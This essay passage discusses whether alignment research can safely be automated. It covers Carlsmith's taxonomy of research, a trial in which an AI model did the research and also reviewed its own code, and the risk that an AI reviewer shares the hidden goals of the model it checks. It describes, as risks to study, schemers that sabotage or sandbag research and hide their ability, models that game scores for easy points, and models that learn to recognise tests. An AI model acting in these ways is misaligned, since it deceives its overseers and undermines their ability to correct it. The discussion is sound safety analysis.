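Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn about this sort of shared mistake in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They argue that even without deliberate sabotage, AI researchers could produce a convincing safety assessment with a serious error that neither people nor other agents notice. The developers would then release a misaligned system because they believed it was safe. This would be worse than finding no solution, because developers who know they have failed can at least decide not to release the system.

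Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth argues that humanity will probably survive if this works for AI, so most of the danger lies in cases where it doesn't. For instance, a training method might produce a system that behaves well until it has enough power to resist correction. No short experiment would reveal the problem, and by the time it appeared it would be too late to try again. The argument is a good reason to study such cases, but it doesn't show how likely they are.

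A reader who commented on *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, contrasts alignment research with research that makes AI more capable. The reader argues that companies can eventually tell from revenue whether capability research has worked, and can usually recover if it fails. For alignment, people have to rely on judgement that may be faulty. The reader concludes that capability research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment research.

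### Three ways of evaluating research

Carlsmith himself is more hopeful, because he thinks some kinds of alignment research are easier to check than others. He distinguishes them by how people evaluate the work.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | An example in alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Number-go-up" | A precise measure improves | Reducing sycophancy on a benchmark |
| "Normal science" | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding out why a model became sycophantic |
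| "Conceptual research" | Thinking and arguing | Deciding what evidence would show that a very powerful system is safe |

The trials by Chen and Wen and their colleagues both belong in the first row. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about the second row too, since physicists and biologists have a good record of recognising progress. He is most concerned about the third row, because in philosophy and in predictions about the distant future, intelligent people disagree for decades and no experiment settles the question.

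Leike had proposed building a "minimum viable product" for alignment, and Carlsmith uses this term for AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He thinks such an AI would be easier to build than an aligned superintelligence and would then help people build one. He expects that experiments can test most of the work needed to get there, so he suggests automating experimental research first. The automated researchers could then run huge numbers of experiments on ways of checking conceptual work, such as having AIs debate a question in front of a human judge.

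One argument for his optimism is that if humans could ever solve alignment alone, they would have to be able to recognise a solution. But Carlsmith points out that people usually have good reason to think a human colleague is trying to get the right answer. With an AI trained to earn approval, they may have only the work itself to go on, so they have to check it more carefully. He also doubts that help from AI can always make up for missing expertise. A large team of untrained people would probably struggle to judge a new result in string theory, even if they split the work into small pieces and listened to AIs argue about it.

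Carlsmith's plan seems sensible, but it may not work in time. He accepts that building even the first automated experts may require some conceptual progress, and that capability research could move too fast for anyone to use the experts' results. He therefore thinks developers must also be willing to slow down.

### When the AI researcher is misaligned

The cases so far involve an AI researcher that is honest or cheats only to get a better score. An AI with its own long-term goals might deliberately sabotage alignment research, or do mediocre work while hiding that it could do better. Carlsmith uses the term "schemer" for an AI that hides such goals in order to gain power. A schemer that designed the next model's training could try to give that model its own goals.

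Human reviewers might overlook a mistake that a scheming model had hidden carefully, and AI reviewers could be worse if they shared that model's goals. In Chen and colleagues' trial, Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and helped look for cheating. This arrangement was reasonable for a model that was only looking for easy points, but it would offer little protection against one with hidden aims.

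Carlsmith discusses three ways forward. The first AIs capable of this research might not be schemers, and in 2025 he thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were. Developers might also be able to detect or prevent scheming. As a last resort, they could use a schemer anyway, under tight security, and accept only work they could check thoroughly. He finds this option frightening and would prefer to stop and look for another plan. If developers did try it, he thinks they should start with experimental work, because people can repeat an experiment without trusting whoever proposed it.

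### Designing systems that people can understand

All these approaches try out many candidates and keep the ones that pass a test. Engineers usually build a bridge or an aircraft differently, from parts whose behaviour they can describe simply and accurately, and they trust the whole largely because they understand the parts. Some people argue that AI safety needs this kind of design, because tests alone can't establish trust in anything complicated.

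Suppose a hospital has two scheduling programs that have each produced 10,000 acceptable rotas. One is a neural network that a search found. The other is an ordinary program in which one part counts each nurse's consecutive nights and another rejects any rota with more than four. Then half the staff catch flu, which never happened in the tests. The manager can read the ordinary program and see that the limit will still hold. She can't be sure the network will keep to it unless she adds a separate check like the one that sidesteps Rice's theorem. A search doesn't favor networks with understandable parts unless its objective rewards them, and most networks that score well won't have them.

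The usual reply is that an AI can only discover something its designers didn't know by searching through possibilities they never considered. Even if people understood every line of a learning program, the program would change as it learned, and after reading a thousand books it would contain ideas nobody had put there. Human designers also search when they try out ideas in their heads. For most things people want from AI, such as conversation or recognising images, networks found by search work far better than anything designed by hand.

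Automated researchers might narrow this gap, because an AI that can design systems out of understandable parts would also benefit from more computing power. Chen and colleagues took a small step in this direction by having their agents explain each method in a paper, which a second monitor compared with the code. A person can therefore read how a method is supposed to work before relying on it. But the explanation covers only the training method, not the resulting network. A researcher may understand a plan to train a model on its own honest answers and still not know whether the model has become honest or only learned which questions are likely to be tests.
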